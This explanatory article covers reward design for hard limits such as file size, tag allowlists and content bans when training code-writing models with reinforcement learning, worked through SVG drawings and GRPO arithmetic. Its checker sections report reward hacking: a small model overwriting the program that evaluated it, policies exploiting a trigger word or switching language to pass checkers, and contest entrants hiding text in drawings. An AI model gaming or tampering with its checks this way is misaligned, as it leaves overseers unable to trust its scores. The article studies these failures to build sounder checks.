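# Reward design for hard output limits in reinforcement learning of code-generating models

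## Code models, reinforcement learning and hard limits

A language model writes code one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. Next, they usually use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. In reinforcement learning, which comes after that, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

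Much of the code people want from these models has to stay within limits. A file may have a maximum size, a system may accept only certain commands, and a website may refuse any document with a script in it. Reward design turns such requirements into the scores that reinforcement learning tries to raise. A short program can check most of these limits, but they still cause problems in training. A model that rarely stays within a limit learns little from a pass-or-fail score, and a model in training often arrives at outputs that pass the check but defeat its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

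### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Suppose the prompt is "a full moon at night" and the task is to draw it in SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that lists shapes, positions and colours for a renderer to turn into a picture. The training program samples several complete outputs, called *rollouts*, from the policy. A reward function gives each rollout a number, its *reward*, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. The next step repeats this with new prompts and the slightly altered policy.

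*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software and sorts the rewards into three families: those from deterministic tools such as compilers and unit tests, those from comparison with a reference answer, and those from a second model that has learned to judge quality. Checks on file size or permitted commands belong to the first family. They give the same result every time and don't require a human to write a reference answer.

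A reward of 1 means little until one knows what else the policy might have earned on the same prompt. Some older methods train a second network to estimate that. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, gets the comparison from the rollouts themselves. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, sets out the procedure. For each prompt the trainer samples a *group* of G rollouts and computes their rewards r_1 to r_G. The *advantage* of rollout i is

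A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's own rewards.

Take a group of eight in which one rollout passes and earns 1, while the other seven fail and earn 0. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The passing rollout has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65. Each failure has −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35. Nothing below depends on the choice.) The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

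| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Rare outcomes get the largest advantages, whether positive or negative. If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that step.

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, raising the reward for a pass from 1 to 10 changes nothing if the reward depends only on passing. Hugging Face warns that the division can bias training according to a question's difficulty, and lets users switch it off. Without the division, the lone pass in the example would have an advantage of +0.875 and each failure −0.125, and the size of the rewards would affect the advantages again.

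The trainer applies a rollout's advantage to all of its tokens. Suppose a drawing with forty good lines fails because of one banned tag. All forty-one lines get the same advantage of −0.38. Training separates the tag from the good lines only over many groups, because the tag appears only in failed drawings, while the good lines also appear in passing ones.

GRPO can also restrain an update in two ways. Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move while the trainer reuses one batch of rollouts, and a penalty can keep the policy close to the version it started from. Under the default settings in Hugging Face's implementation, neither restrains the update. The trainer makes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect, and the penalty is off because several recent studies found it unnecessary. Keeping the code sensible therefore depends mostly on the reward, and little else can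 make up for a gap in the reward's definition.

### Hard limits and preferences

A *hard limit* is a rule that a single output either meets or breaks. Under a limit of 10,000 bytes, every file of 10,000 bytes or fewer complies equally, and a file of 10,001 bytes fails as badly as one of a million. A *checker* is the program that tests whether an output meets the limit.

A preference for shorter output ranks any two files of different length, but it can give way to other aims. A developer might accept 500 extra bytes for a much better picture, and must decide when writing the reward how much improvement justifies a given increase in length. Masud and colleagues describe a system that makes this kind of trade-off, EffiReasonTrans, which translates code between programming languages. Its reward is mainly the share of unit tests that the translation passes, with a length term added for efficiency.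 A hard limit allows no such trade-off. If the limit is 10,000 bytes, a file of 10,001 bytes is unacceptable however good the picture is.

Technical standards often use capitalized words to distinguish requirements from recommendations. IETF's *SVG-TINY-PS* (2026), a draft specification for a restricted form of SVG, requires every file to have a title (the element "MUST be present") and recommends a maximum title length of 64 characters ("SHOULD"). A checker for the draft has to fail a file without a title, but it might deduct a few points at most for a title of 70 characters.

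Most published work on hard limits for code models concerns output size, permitted syntax or forbidden content. Size limits are the simplest to state, though researchers measure size in different units. *CANVAS* (2026), a paper on generating SVG from text, caps the total number of tokens, the number of segments a parser divides the drawing into, and the number of tokens between consecutive segment boundaries. Generation that exceeds any cap ends in a failure state and yields no drawing. The caps serve a partly mathematical purpose, which is to guarantee that every rollout stops.

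Limits on syntax are usually written as an *allowlist*, a list of everything that is permitted. Iconify's *Validating SVG*, the documentation for a tool that cleans up icon files, describes a list of all allowed tags and the attributes each may have. Any tag not on the list fails, so nobody has to foresee unfamiliar tags.

A content ban may use a *denylist*, which names what is forbidden and allows everything else. A ban may also cover something that no list of tags can capture, such as readable words in a picture, because an author can draw words as plain curves without using a text element. Whoever writes the checker for such a ban has to decide what counts as a violation.

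### The competition "Drawing with LLMs"

In 2025 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ran a competition with a limit of each kind. Entrants in "Drawing with LLMs" had to produce SVG code from short text descriptions such as "purple pyramids spiraling around a bronze cone", and the organisers scored how well the pictures matched the descriptions. According to Ansah's *Natural Language to SVG Generation by Enforcing Constraints through Reinforcement Learning*, each SVG could be at most 10,000 bytes and could use only elements and attributes from an allowlist, which left out CSS style elements. It could not contain raster image data (pictures stored as pixels) or data from an external source.

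This file, of about 130 bytes, draws a pale moon on a dark sky and obeys all of them:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <rect width="100" height="100" fill="navy"/>
  <circle cx="70" cy="30" r="12" fill="ivory"/>
</svg>
```

To break the size rule it is enough to add stars:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <rect width="100" height="100" fill="navy"/>
  <circle cx="70" cy="30" r="12" fill="ivory"/>
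  <circle cx="12" cy="40" r="1" fill="white"/>
  ... 249 more stars like the last one ...
</svg>
```

Each star takes 44 bytes, so 250 stars take 11,000 bytes. The file fails because it exceeds the size limit, even though every line is valid and the drawing may well be the better one.

The next variant moves the colour of the moon into a style sheet:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <style>circle { fill: ivory }</style>
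  <rect width="100" height="100" fill="navy"/>
  <circle cx="70" cy="30" r="12"/>
</svg>
```

A web browser renders the invalid file exactly as it renders the valid one. The violation is only in the code, so a reward based only on the rendered image would miss it.

Here, finally, the moon is a photograph from another file:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <rect width="100" height="100" fill="navy"/>
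  <image href="moon.png" x="58" y="18" width="24" height="24"/>
</svg>
```

Iconify gives a similar sample that fetches a remote image. On a website, this raises privacy and security concerns. In a drawing contest, the rule also keeps entrants from pasting in a finished picture. An allowlist without the image element would catch this file too, but a separate rule on content is still useful because a permitted element may have an attribute that points to outside data.

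An empty drawing, with just an opening svg tag and a closing one, satisfies all three rules. A reward for compliance must therefore be combined with a *task reward*, which measures whether the code does its job, in this competition matching the description. That measure also had weaknesses. According to *SVG Diffusion*, clarkkev's code release for the fourth-place entry, the top two entrants had found out how to hide text in their drawings.

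### Binary and sparse rewards

The most direct way to turn a hard limit into a reward is to assign 1 to rollouts that pass the checker and 0 to those that don't. A reward with only two values is *binary*. A reward is *sparse* when most rollouts receive no reward, so the policy has few successes to learn from.

Whether a binary reward is sparse depends on the policy and the prompts as well as on the rule. A policy that draws small, simple pictures will stay under 10,000 bytes nearly every time, so its size reward is binary but not sparse. With prompts for crowded street scenes, the same policy may meet the limit so rarely that the reward becomes sparse.

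Combining requirements makes sparse rewards much more likely. If a policy meets each of three independent limits 80% of the time, it meets all three in about 51% of rollouts. If only one in ten of those compliant drawings is good enough to count as a success, about 5% of rollouts succeed. Unit tests for ordinary programs also make rewards sparse, even without special limits, because a nearly correct program can fail every test. Masud and colleagues found that sparse feedback is the main challenge both in rewarding generated code by running it and in automated program repair.

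### Why train for compliance at all

A checker that can score rollouts during training can also filter outputs afterwards. Instead of training the model, the developer could run the checker on each finished file, discard the failures and sample again. This is often the sensible choice for a small job, such as making twenty icons, because training takes a lot of compute. Hugging Face's introductory example uses a model of only half a billion parameters and still occupies eight GPUs for about a day.

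The first reason to train is to reduce the number of rejected samples. If a fraction p of outputs passes, the developer needs 1/p samples on average for each usable file: two when half of them pass, twenty when one in twenty does. Ansah records that the Kaggle competition required the system to return each SVG within five minutes and finish the whole set in under nine hours. If each attempt takes thirty seconds, the system can make ten per prompt. A policy that passes half the time will almost certainly produce a legal file in ten attempts. One that passes 5% of the time will do so for only about 40% of prompts, and for the rest the developer has to submit a stock drawing that is legal but worthless. The nine-hour limit is tighter for sets of more than 108 prompts, because it leaves less than five minutes per prompt on average.

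A filter can also favour plain drawings, because it can only choose among the files that the policy already writes. If the policy has never had to work within 10,000 bytes, its detailed drawings will tend to exceed the limit and be rejected, while its plain ones get through. Repairing the rejected files is also difficult. Cutting a file off at byte 10,000 normally removes the closing tags and leaves it malformed. Deleting the style element from the variant above makes the file legal but turns the moon black, SVG's default colour. Reinforcement learning with a task reward can in principle do better, because it rewards drawings that are both legal and good, and so rewards economical ways of drawing the same thing.

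The competition offers little direct evidence for this. Ansah fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model for writing code, on example drawings, and found that it still occasionally broke the rules, for instance by using disallowed tags. He then applied GRPO with a reward that combined checks on the output with a score for how well it matched the prompt, and reports compliance near 100% in internal evaluations. He does not give the violation rate before GRPO or the number of test drawings, and he did not compare the result with filtering the fine-tuned model's output. The result makes it plausible that training can bring a policy close to full compliance with limits like these, but it is unknown how much the training gained over resampling.

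The filter is still needed after training, because the policy remains a probability distribution and reinforcement learning makes violations rarer without ruling them out. A policy that complies 99% of the time would still break a rule in about five of every 500 drawings. A developer who cannot accept those five can keep the filter running, which then requires only a handful of extra samples rather than the thousands needed before training.

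## Turning a limit into an automatic check

A checker can wrongly pass an output that breaks the limit (a *false acceptance*) or wrongly fail one that complies (a *false rejection*). When a developer uses the checker only to filter finished files, each error affects one file. During training, an error also changes the policy, which will then write more files like those wrongly accepted and fewer like those wrongly rejected.

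### One rollout, step by step

Suppose the policy answers the prompt about the full moon with a paragraph of planning, an SVG file in a code block and a closing remark. The checker must first extract the file. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares five rewards for code models, and the simplest gives a reward whenever the extracted code isn't empty. That rule doesn't settle which block to take if the response contains both a draft and a final version. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs for optimisation problems and required exactly one block of reasoning followed by exactly one block of code. This removes the ambiguity but fails good code in the wrong format. Ansah used a laxer check, which gave a structure reward of 1.0 to any text that began with `<svg`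 and ended with `</svg>`, regardless of what came between them.

Next comes the size of the extracted file. Here the unit matters, as these two lines show:

```
<title>Moon</title>
<title>満月の夜</title>
```

In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text files, a 19-character title takes 19 bytes if it is all ASCII, but 27 if four of its characters are Japanese, because each of those takes three bytes. Python's `len` function counts characters when it receives text. A checker that uses it to enforce a 10,000-byte limit would accept a 9,995-character file that contains the Japanese title and is otherwise ASCII, although the file has 10,003 bytes.

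Tokens differ from both, and the number of tokens in a file depends on the model. Some models use a separate token for every digit, so the coordinate `12.375` takes six tokens for six bytes, while the word `transparent` may take one token for eleven bytes. A cap on tokens during training usually covers the whole response as well, so a policy that writes a long plan can hit the cap even when its file is tiny. Some training programs, such as that of Ouyang and colleagues, also cut generated code to a fixed maximum length before evaluating it, which protects the evaluator from enormous outputs. A size checker has to measure the file before this cut, or every oversized file will appear to comply.

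The checker then parses the text into a *syntax tree*, which records the file's elements or statements and how they nest. Parsers differ in strictness. The ampersand in `<title>Moon & stars</title>` makes an SVG file malformed, but a lenient parser written for web pages accepts it. If the checker uses the lenient parser and the receiving system uses a strict one, the checker will pass files that the system can't open.

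Once it has the tree, the checker compares each element and attribute with its lists. A small mistake in this step can make it reject a whole class of legal drawings. For example, SVG's name for a gradual change of colour is `linearGradient`, with a capital G. A checker that lowercases names before looking them up in a correctly spelled list will fail every drawing with such a gradient.

Checking some limits requires running or rendering the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted time, memory and access. The sandbox in *CodeDance* (2026) gives each execution its own working directory, so one rollout can't read files left by another. Isolation also has to protect the checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describes an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Phi-4-mini, a small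 model, eventually did so in 99.9% of rollouts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems.

The final step is to record the result with a reason, since a zero alone doesn't show why a response failed. OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment*, a published scorer for drawings of animals riding vehicles, attaches a reason code to each rejection. It distinguishes a response with no SVG from one cut off by the token cap, since only the first suggests that the model ignored the request. NVIDIA's *Rollout Health Checks* likewise keep failed model calls and unreadable records separate from answer correctness.

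Failures in the scoring system need particular care. OpenEnv's score combines a geometry check with a second model's judgment of the picture. If the second model fails to respond, its part of the score stays at zero and the sample is marked for the trainer to drop or retry. Shifting the full weight to geometry would have raised the scores of some drawings just because the judge failed, and a policy could then gain reward by breaking the judge. If the policy's own program loops forever, the timeout should count as a failed check rather than a dropped sample. Otherwise, the policy could avoid low scores by writing programs that hang.

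### Which kind of check to use

The simplest check searches the code for a string of characters. Massoudi and colleagues gave a small bonus to programs that contained any of 14 words, including "graph", "edge" and "dag". The comment `# no graph needed` would falsely earn the bonus, and so would a variable called `knowledge`, which contains "edge". String searches can also cause false rejections. A search for "style", meant to enforce the ban on style elements, fails a permitted drawing titled "Japanese-style garden". Inspecting the syntax tree avoids these mistakes because the tree separates the names of elements and functions from comments and ordinary text.

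Inspecting the parsed tree fails in subtler ways. OpenEnv's geometry check looked for wheels in the parsed file but ignored the `use` element, which lets a shape be defined once and placed several times. A drawing of a capybara on a unicycle scored 0.333 for structure before the developers fixed this and 1.000 afterwards.

Crude string rules can still be useful. Massoudi and colleagues also deducted 0.2 from programs that contained "sorted" and "weight" but not "interactions", a sign that the program sorted items by weight and ignored how they affect one another. Without the structural rules, the trained model's programs found valid solutions for 74.8% of problems, compared with 97.8% with the rules, though results varied widely between runs. These rules only guided the policy, and the reward for a good solution depended on a separate program that counted actual violations. A string search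 that enforces a hard limit by itself lacks that second check.

A denylist misses anything its author forgot to include. Grida's *Untrusted SVG rendering* explains that an SVG file can run scripts by several distinct routes, and that a defence has to cover all of them. A denylist that contains only the `script` element will accept a circle with an `onclick` attribute that runs the same code. An allowlist blocks the attribute but tends to reject harmless things that its author didn't foresee. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 checks on the syntax tree of model-written programs. One of them raised security warnings about names it didn't recognise, although the program itself defined them in helper functions nested inside the main one.

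For a small language such as a subset of SVG, developers can add missing legitimate items to an allowlist one at a time. General-purpose code has too many legitimate functions to list completely, so a denylist may be more practical. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses Bandit, a scanner that flags risky Python constructs such as `eval`, and subtracts a penalty for serious findings instead of failing the program. A penalty makes sense because the scanner will sometimes be wrong, but it creates a preference for safer code rather than a hard limit.

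All these checks are *static*: they read the code without running it. They are appealing largely because they are fast. Ouyang and colleagues found that rewards based on running the code nearly doubled training time for some models, and that a static quality score was the better training signal for three of the four models they tested. However, static checks miss problems that appear only when the code runs. For example, a file may contain two hundred permitted circles, all outside the visible area, and pass every check but produce a blank picture.

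Run-time checks miss problems that only the source reveals. An embedded photograph, for example, looks like a convincing drawing once rendered. OpenEnv therefore checks the source before rendering, which also saves money because files that fail never reach the renderer or the judge. Its developers found that an image test based on the number of edges rejected legitimate drawings made of large filled shapes.

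### What checker errors do to training

Suppose a checker accepts a fraction a of the outputs that break the limit and rejects a fraction b of those that comply, and that its mistakes are otherwise random. With a reward of 1 for passing, a compliant output earns 1 − b on average and a violating one earns a. The difference between them, which is what training can learn from, is

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7, so the average benefit of complying is 70% of what a perfect checker would give. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about compliance, and below zero it rewards violations more than compliance on average. Gupta and Joshi report that policies often tolerate a lot of random error. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with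 correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the policy can learn the pattern. In another study in the survey, researchers built a checker for arithmetic answers that wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When they made a trigger work only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain how a policy can learn from a rare error. If the checker correctly fails seven rollouts in a group of eight and passes one by mistake, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a real success would get.

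However, the policy can only exploit a loophole that it can reach. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, weak unit tests for a standard set of Python problems inflated the training reward, but accuracy on separate problems didn't suffer, and wrongly accepted programs became no more common over 800 steps.

False rejections mostly slow learning, but they can also change what the policy writes. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that answered in Chinese to get round a checker that rejected English. Similarly, a checker that mishandles `linearGradient` will produce a policy that draws without gradients, and the training curve will still look healthy. The two bugs in OpenEnv's scorer weren't visible in aggregate scores, but became obvious when its developers rendered the low-scoring drawings and looked at them. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs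 at the start and end of training, because those outputs change in between.

### Rejecting or cleaning

A checker can also clean a file by removing what breaks the rules and passing on the rest. Web software often does this to block malicious scripts. Salesforce's *SVG Allowlist for Lightning Web Security* lists the elements that may stay in a file, and all others are removed. In the drawing tool tldraw, the function documented in *sanitizeSvg* removes dangerous elements, attributes and addresses, and returns an empty string if the file is malformed or nothing safe remains.

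The choice between rejecting a file and cleaning it determines what the policy learns about the violation. A drawing might contain a script that has no visible effect. If the checker rejects the file, the rollout gets no reward and training makes scripts rarer. If a cleaner removes the script before scoring, the drawing gets the same reward as it would have without one, so training doesn't discourage scripts and the developer has to keep the cleaner in place afterward. Removing a style element, however, turns the moon black. The picture then matches its description less well, so training somewhat discourages style elements, but only where the lost style affects the score.

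Cleaning has an advantage over rejection when nearly every rollout contains a violation. Rejection would give almost the whole group a reward of zero, while cleaning lets a good drawing with one stray tag earn credit for the drawing. A developer can keep both signals by checking the original file for compliance and using a cleaned copy only for the task reward.

A cleaner borrowed from another project may not enforce the right rules. tldraw's function deliberately keeps style elements, which the Kaggle competition banned, and `foreignObject` elements, which embed other kinds of content and are rejected by OpenEnv. If the function returns an empty string, that string would also pass any size limit and any denylist, so the checker has to treat an empty result as a failure.

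### The watercolour project

In August 2026 Surya Narreddi, who works in art and design, posted a video of watercolours that a language model had painted by writing JavaScript. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) reproduces an earlier stage of his work, limited to flowers, with open code and data. The policy is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, which writes a program of about 150 lines for p5.brush, a library that simulates pigment spreading on textured paper. The subject was a peach hibiscus in each training run.

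The library has 47 drawing methods, and the system prompt allows ten of them. These ten let the model paint circles and other filled shapes and control how far the colour bleeds. The other 37 include lines, hatching and custom brushes, which would spoil the watercolour look. The prompt lists the ten methods without documentation because models given a long reference tended to invent methods that don't exist.

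A gate rejects sketches that don't compile, that bypass the library to call the underlying drawing functions, or that put no real pigment on the canvas. It also rejects attempts to trick the scorer, such as writing text in the picture. Hugging Face doesn't name the ten-method rule among the gate's conditions, so that allowlist may have worked only as an instruction. The full reward, with each term between 0 and 1, is

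R = 0.05 × gate + 0.05 × length + 0.60 × judge + 0.30 × HPSv3

The length term slightly favours longer programs. The judge is a vision model that compares the new painting with four references, with each pair presented in both orders. Its score is the share of comparisons the new painting wins. The references come from a pool of 178 pictures painted by other language models and rated by hand by the article's author. Half the references in each draw come from the lower of two tiers, so that a weak policy can sometimes win. HPSv3 is a separate model that predicts how much people would like an image.

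Hugging Face trained three versions that differed only in how they split 0.90 of the weight between the judge and HPSv3. Each step used one group of eight rollouts.

| Run | Judge weight | HPSv3 weight | Steps | Mean reward, first third | Mean reward, final third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| judge-led | 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| hps-led | 0.30 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| hps-only | 0.00 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

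The rewards can't be compared between rows because each run optimised a different mixture. Within each run, the policy first learned to avoid near-blank canvases and shapeless washes. In the judge-led run, the number of rollouts scoring under 0.3 fell from 99 in the first third to 16 in the last. HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-judge-led*, the model's page, also reports that the judge's score rose from 0.36 to 0.70 and the share of the canvas covered in paint rose from 0.11 to 0.23. Without the judge, the policy improved mostly by failing less often. HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-only* shows that coverage rose only from 0.107 to 0.143 and that the best painting in each group hardly improved. Some of the difference may be chance, since there was only one run per mixture and a single subject, and nobody has tested whether the judge gives the same picture the same score twice.

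Several earlier runs had learned nothing, and changing the reward didn't help, because the learning rate was too low and training applied to only ten of the model's forty layers. Hugging Face also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because one gate rejection was shrinking all the other advantages in the group.

Another fault was that a rollout received 0, the same as a worthless painting, when a render timed out or a scorer didn't respond. This happened in about 1.5% of rollouts across all runs and 5.2% in the worst one. If such failures are independent, about one in nine groups of eight contains at least one at the 1.5% rate, and about one in three does at 5.2%. If seven paintings earn 0.7 and the renderer fails to finish an equally good eighth, the group's mean drops to 0.61. The eighth painting then gets an advantage of −0.61, and training pushes the policy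 away from a painting that was never scored. Renders took between 69 and 96 seconds and the deadline was 90, so some sound paintings were at risk. The code now returns "None" for these failures, and the trainer excludes the rollout from its group.

The system prompt also asked for 15 to 30 filled shapes. The policy drew between seven and nine on average, and no term in the reward counted them. The number of shapes correlated at most weakly with reward in each of the three runs, so training did little to encourage drawing more. Enforcing the instruction would require counting shapes while the sketch runs, because a loop can draw twenty petals from a single `circle` call in the source.

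## Combining limit checks with the reward for the task

A limit checker returns pass or fail, while a task reward is usually a score on a scale. GRPO needs a single advantage for each rollout, so the developer has to combine the two. The method they choose determines whether a drawing that breaks a limit can outscore one that complies. Less obviously, it also affects how well the training signal distinguishes good compliant drawings from poor ones.

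### Sums, gates and penalty tiers

Suppose the policy has drawn the full moon three times. The first drawing is plain and has a quality score of 0.40 out of 1. The second is good and scores 0.80. Both files are under 10,000 bytes. The third drawing is excellent and scores 0.95, but its file is 12,000 bytes. Let q be the quality score, and let c be 1 if the file passes the checker and 0 if it fails.

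A *weighted sum* adds the two:

R = w_q × q + w_c × c

With weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for compliance, the oversized drawing earns 0.76 and the plain legal one only 0.52. The limit is then only a preference, since breaking it lowers the reward by just 0.2. To make it binding, w_c has to be larger than the most that quality can add, which here is w_q. With weights of 0.4 for quality and 0.6 for compliance, the oversized drawing scores 0.38, below both legal ones.

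A *gate* multiplies them:

R = c × q

With a gate, every violation scores 0 and there are no weights to tune. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a gate to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to draw SVG pictures from captions. A response passes if it follows a fixed template, its SVG renders without an error, and the SVG contains no text elements. Only responses that pass earn a score for how well the picture matches the caption.

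A weakness of a pure gate is that a legal drawing with a quality of 0 earns no more than an illegal one. Chen and colleagues largely avoid this by rescaling their similarity measure, which runs from −1 to 1, to between 0 and 1. A legal drawing with no resemblance to its caption (a similarity of 0) therefore still earns 0.5.

Masud and colleagues recommend a correctness filter or a constrained combination for tasks such as code generation and program repair, where running the code is a reliable test of whether it is correct. For tasks without such a test, such as completing a fragment of a program, they recommend weighted sums of normalised scores. Most hard limits belong in the first group because a short program can check them.

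A developer can also grade violations by severity. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, train a model that converts an image into SVG, receives a rendering of its first draft and writes a corrected version. Their visual reward V gives a weight of 0.3 to pixel similarity, 0.5 to similarity of content and 0.2 to compact code. Penalties then apply in tiers:

- R = −0.5 if the code is missing or fails to render
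- R = V − 0.3 if the response breaks the required template
- R = V otherwise

V can't be negative, so any drawing that renders scores at least −0.3, and the first tier ensures that a drawing that fails to render always scores lower. The second tier only subtracts 0.3, so a drawing with a V of 0.9 in the wrong template earns 0.6, more than a correctly formatted drawing with a V of 0.5. That may be acceptable for a template, which a program can often repair afterwards, but it would be wrong for a file-size limit.

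The three moon drawings show the difference:

| Method | Plain, legal | Good, legal | Excellent, oversized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Sum, weights 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Gate | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Lighter tier (subtract 0.3) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Severe tier (replace with −0.5) | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.50 |

None of these methods rules out a nearly empty file. In RefineSVG, a blank white canvas renders, so it avoids the severe penalty. If the target image is mostly white and the mean squared pixel error is 0.1, the canvas earns about 0.22 for pixel similarity and 0.20 for compact code.

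There is little evidence on which method works best. The RefineSVG experiments varied the weights of the three visual terms and found only small differences in quality, but they didn't vary the penalties. The evaluation measured pictures and code length rather than how often a response fell into each tier. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their gate with a sum.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

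A fixed penalty may be too weak at the start of training and needlessly strong later. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, let the training program adjust it. They trained models to solve mathematics problems with shorter reasoning. For a response of L tokens and a target of T tokens, the reward is

R = r − λ × max(0, L/T − 1)

where r is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and λ is the penalty weight. The program clips the result to lie between −1 and 1. After each update of the policy, it also updates the weight:

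λ ← λ + α × (average of L/T − 1)

Here α is a small step size, and λ stays between 0 and 1. With a target of 4,000 tokens and a step size of 0.005, a batch that averages 9,000 tokens raises λ from 0.1 to about 0.106. Once the average drops below 4,000, λ starts to fall. In the run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, λ peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. By the end, nearly all training responses were within the target. A constant penalty of 0.1 achieved the same result more slowly.

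The update controls the average length, which is much weaker than enforcing a hard limit. If the target is 4,000 tokens, and half the responses have 2,000 tokens and half have 6,000, the average is on target and λ doesn't rise, although half the responses are too long. Li and colleagues began with a limit on every response, found it hard to enforce directly with reinforcement learning, and limited the average instead. This is reasonable if the aim is to reduce computing costs, which depend on the total number of tokens. It doesn't work for a website that rejects files over 10,000 bytes, because the website will reject a 16,000-byte file even if another file has only 4,000 bytes.

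Even the average length exceeded the target on the main test problems, four sets of competition problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 5,873 tokens with a target of 4,000, down from 15,727, and a larger model averaged 12,042 with a target of 8,000, down from 19,553. On two tests of general reasoning, both models' averages were within the target. The clipping may explain some of the excess on harder problems. A wrong answer already earns −1, the lowest possible reward, so the penalty can't reduce it further, whether the answer is 2,000 tokens long or 30,000.

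A penalty proportional to the excess also does little to deter small violations. Suppose it were applied to the moon drawings, with quality as the task reward. The 12,000-byte drawing is 20% over the limit, so λ would have to exceed 2.75 for it to score below the plain legal drawing. If the same picture took 10,001 bytes, λ would have to exceed 5,500.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) counts violations instead. Each output scores 1 if it breaks a limit and 0 if it doesn't, and the program learns a weight for each limit. A file one byte over the limit counts as much as one that is far over, and the average score is the violation rate. This is closer to a hard limit, but it still controls a rate. If the developer tolerates 1%, the weight stops rising once only one file in a hundred breaks the limit.

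Setting the tolerated rate to zero is also a problem because the weight then rises after every batch that contains a violation and never falls. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that if a policy takes a long time to discover how to comply, the weight can become very large, cause huge updates and destabilise training. The paper proposes making the weights of all the limits and the main task add up to 1. This bounds the updates, but a limit that the policy keeps breaking can still take nearly all the weight from the task.

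### Ansah's reward for legal SVG

The Kaggle competition had three hard limits, and the reward that Ansah published for it is a sum of five terms:

| Term | What earns it | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tags | Each of four tags that mark off the reasoning and the answer | 0.25 each, up to 1.0 |
| Format | The tagged blocks in the right order | 0.5 |
| Size | An SVG of at most 10,000 bytes | +0.5, or −1.0 if larger |
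| Structure | Text that opens and closes as an SVG file | 1.0 |
| Similarity | A picture that matches the prompt | 0 to 1.0 |

Ansah gives no weights for the reward terms. If they are added without weights, the maximum is 4.0, and an empty SVG in the right format gets 3.0 before similarity is counted. Exceeding the size limit changes the size term from +0.5 to −1.0, which lowers the total by 1.5. Similarity can add at most 1.0, so a perfect picture in an oversized file gets 2.5, less than the empty drawing. The size term therefore works as a hard limit even though it is only one term in a sum.

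GRPO removes most of the incentive to draw nothing that the 3.0 points for an empty drawing would otherwise create. When all eight rollouts in a group are correctly formatted and within the size limit, each receives the same 3.0, and subtracting the group's mean cancels it. A blank canvas with a similarity of 0.1 then gets a lower advantage than a drawing of a moon with a similarity of 0.4, as it would if the shared reward were 0 or 300. The format and size rewards affect the policy update only when rollouts in the same group differ in format or size.

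The policy can still get a higher reward by being cautious. Suppose extra detail raises similarity by 0.10 but might push the file over the size limit. A violation lowers the reward by 1.5, so adding the detail is worthwhile only if the risk of a violation is below about 7%. The policy can't measure the exact size of its file as it writes, so this reward probably favours drawings well below 10,000 bytes. Ansah reports that the policy at first found ways to raise its reward without drawing better, but he doesn't describe them.

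A larger gap in the reward is that no published term checks the other two limits, the allowlist and the ban on raster images and outside data. A drawing with a banned style element therefore earns the same reward as a legal drawing that looks the same. An embedded photograph might earn more, because it could raise the similarity score. That loophole may have been hard to exploit, since a language model is unlikely to write out a working photograph as text. Banned tags are easier to write, and Ansah's fine-tuned model sometimes wrote them before reinforcement learning.

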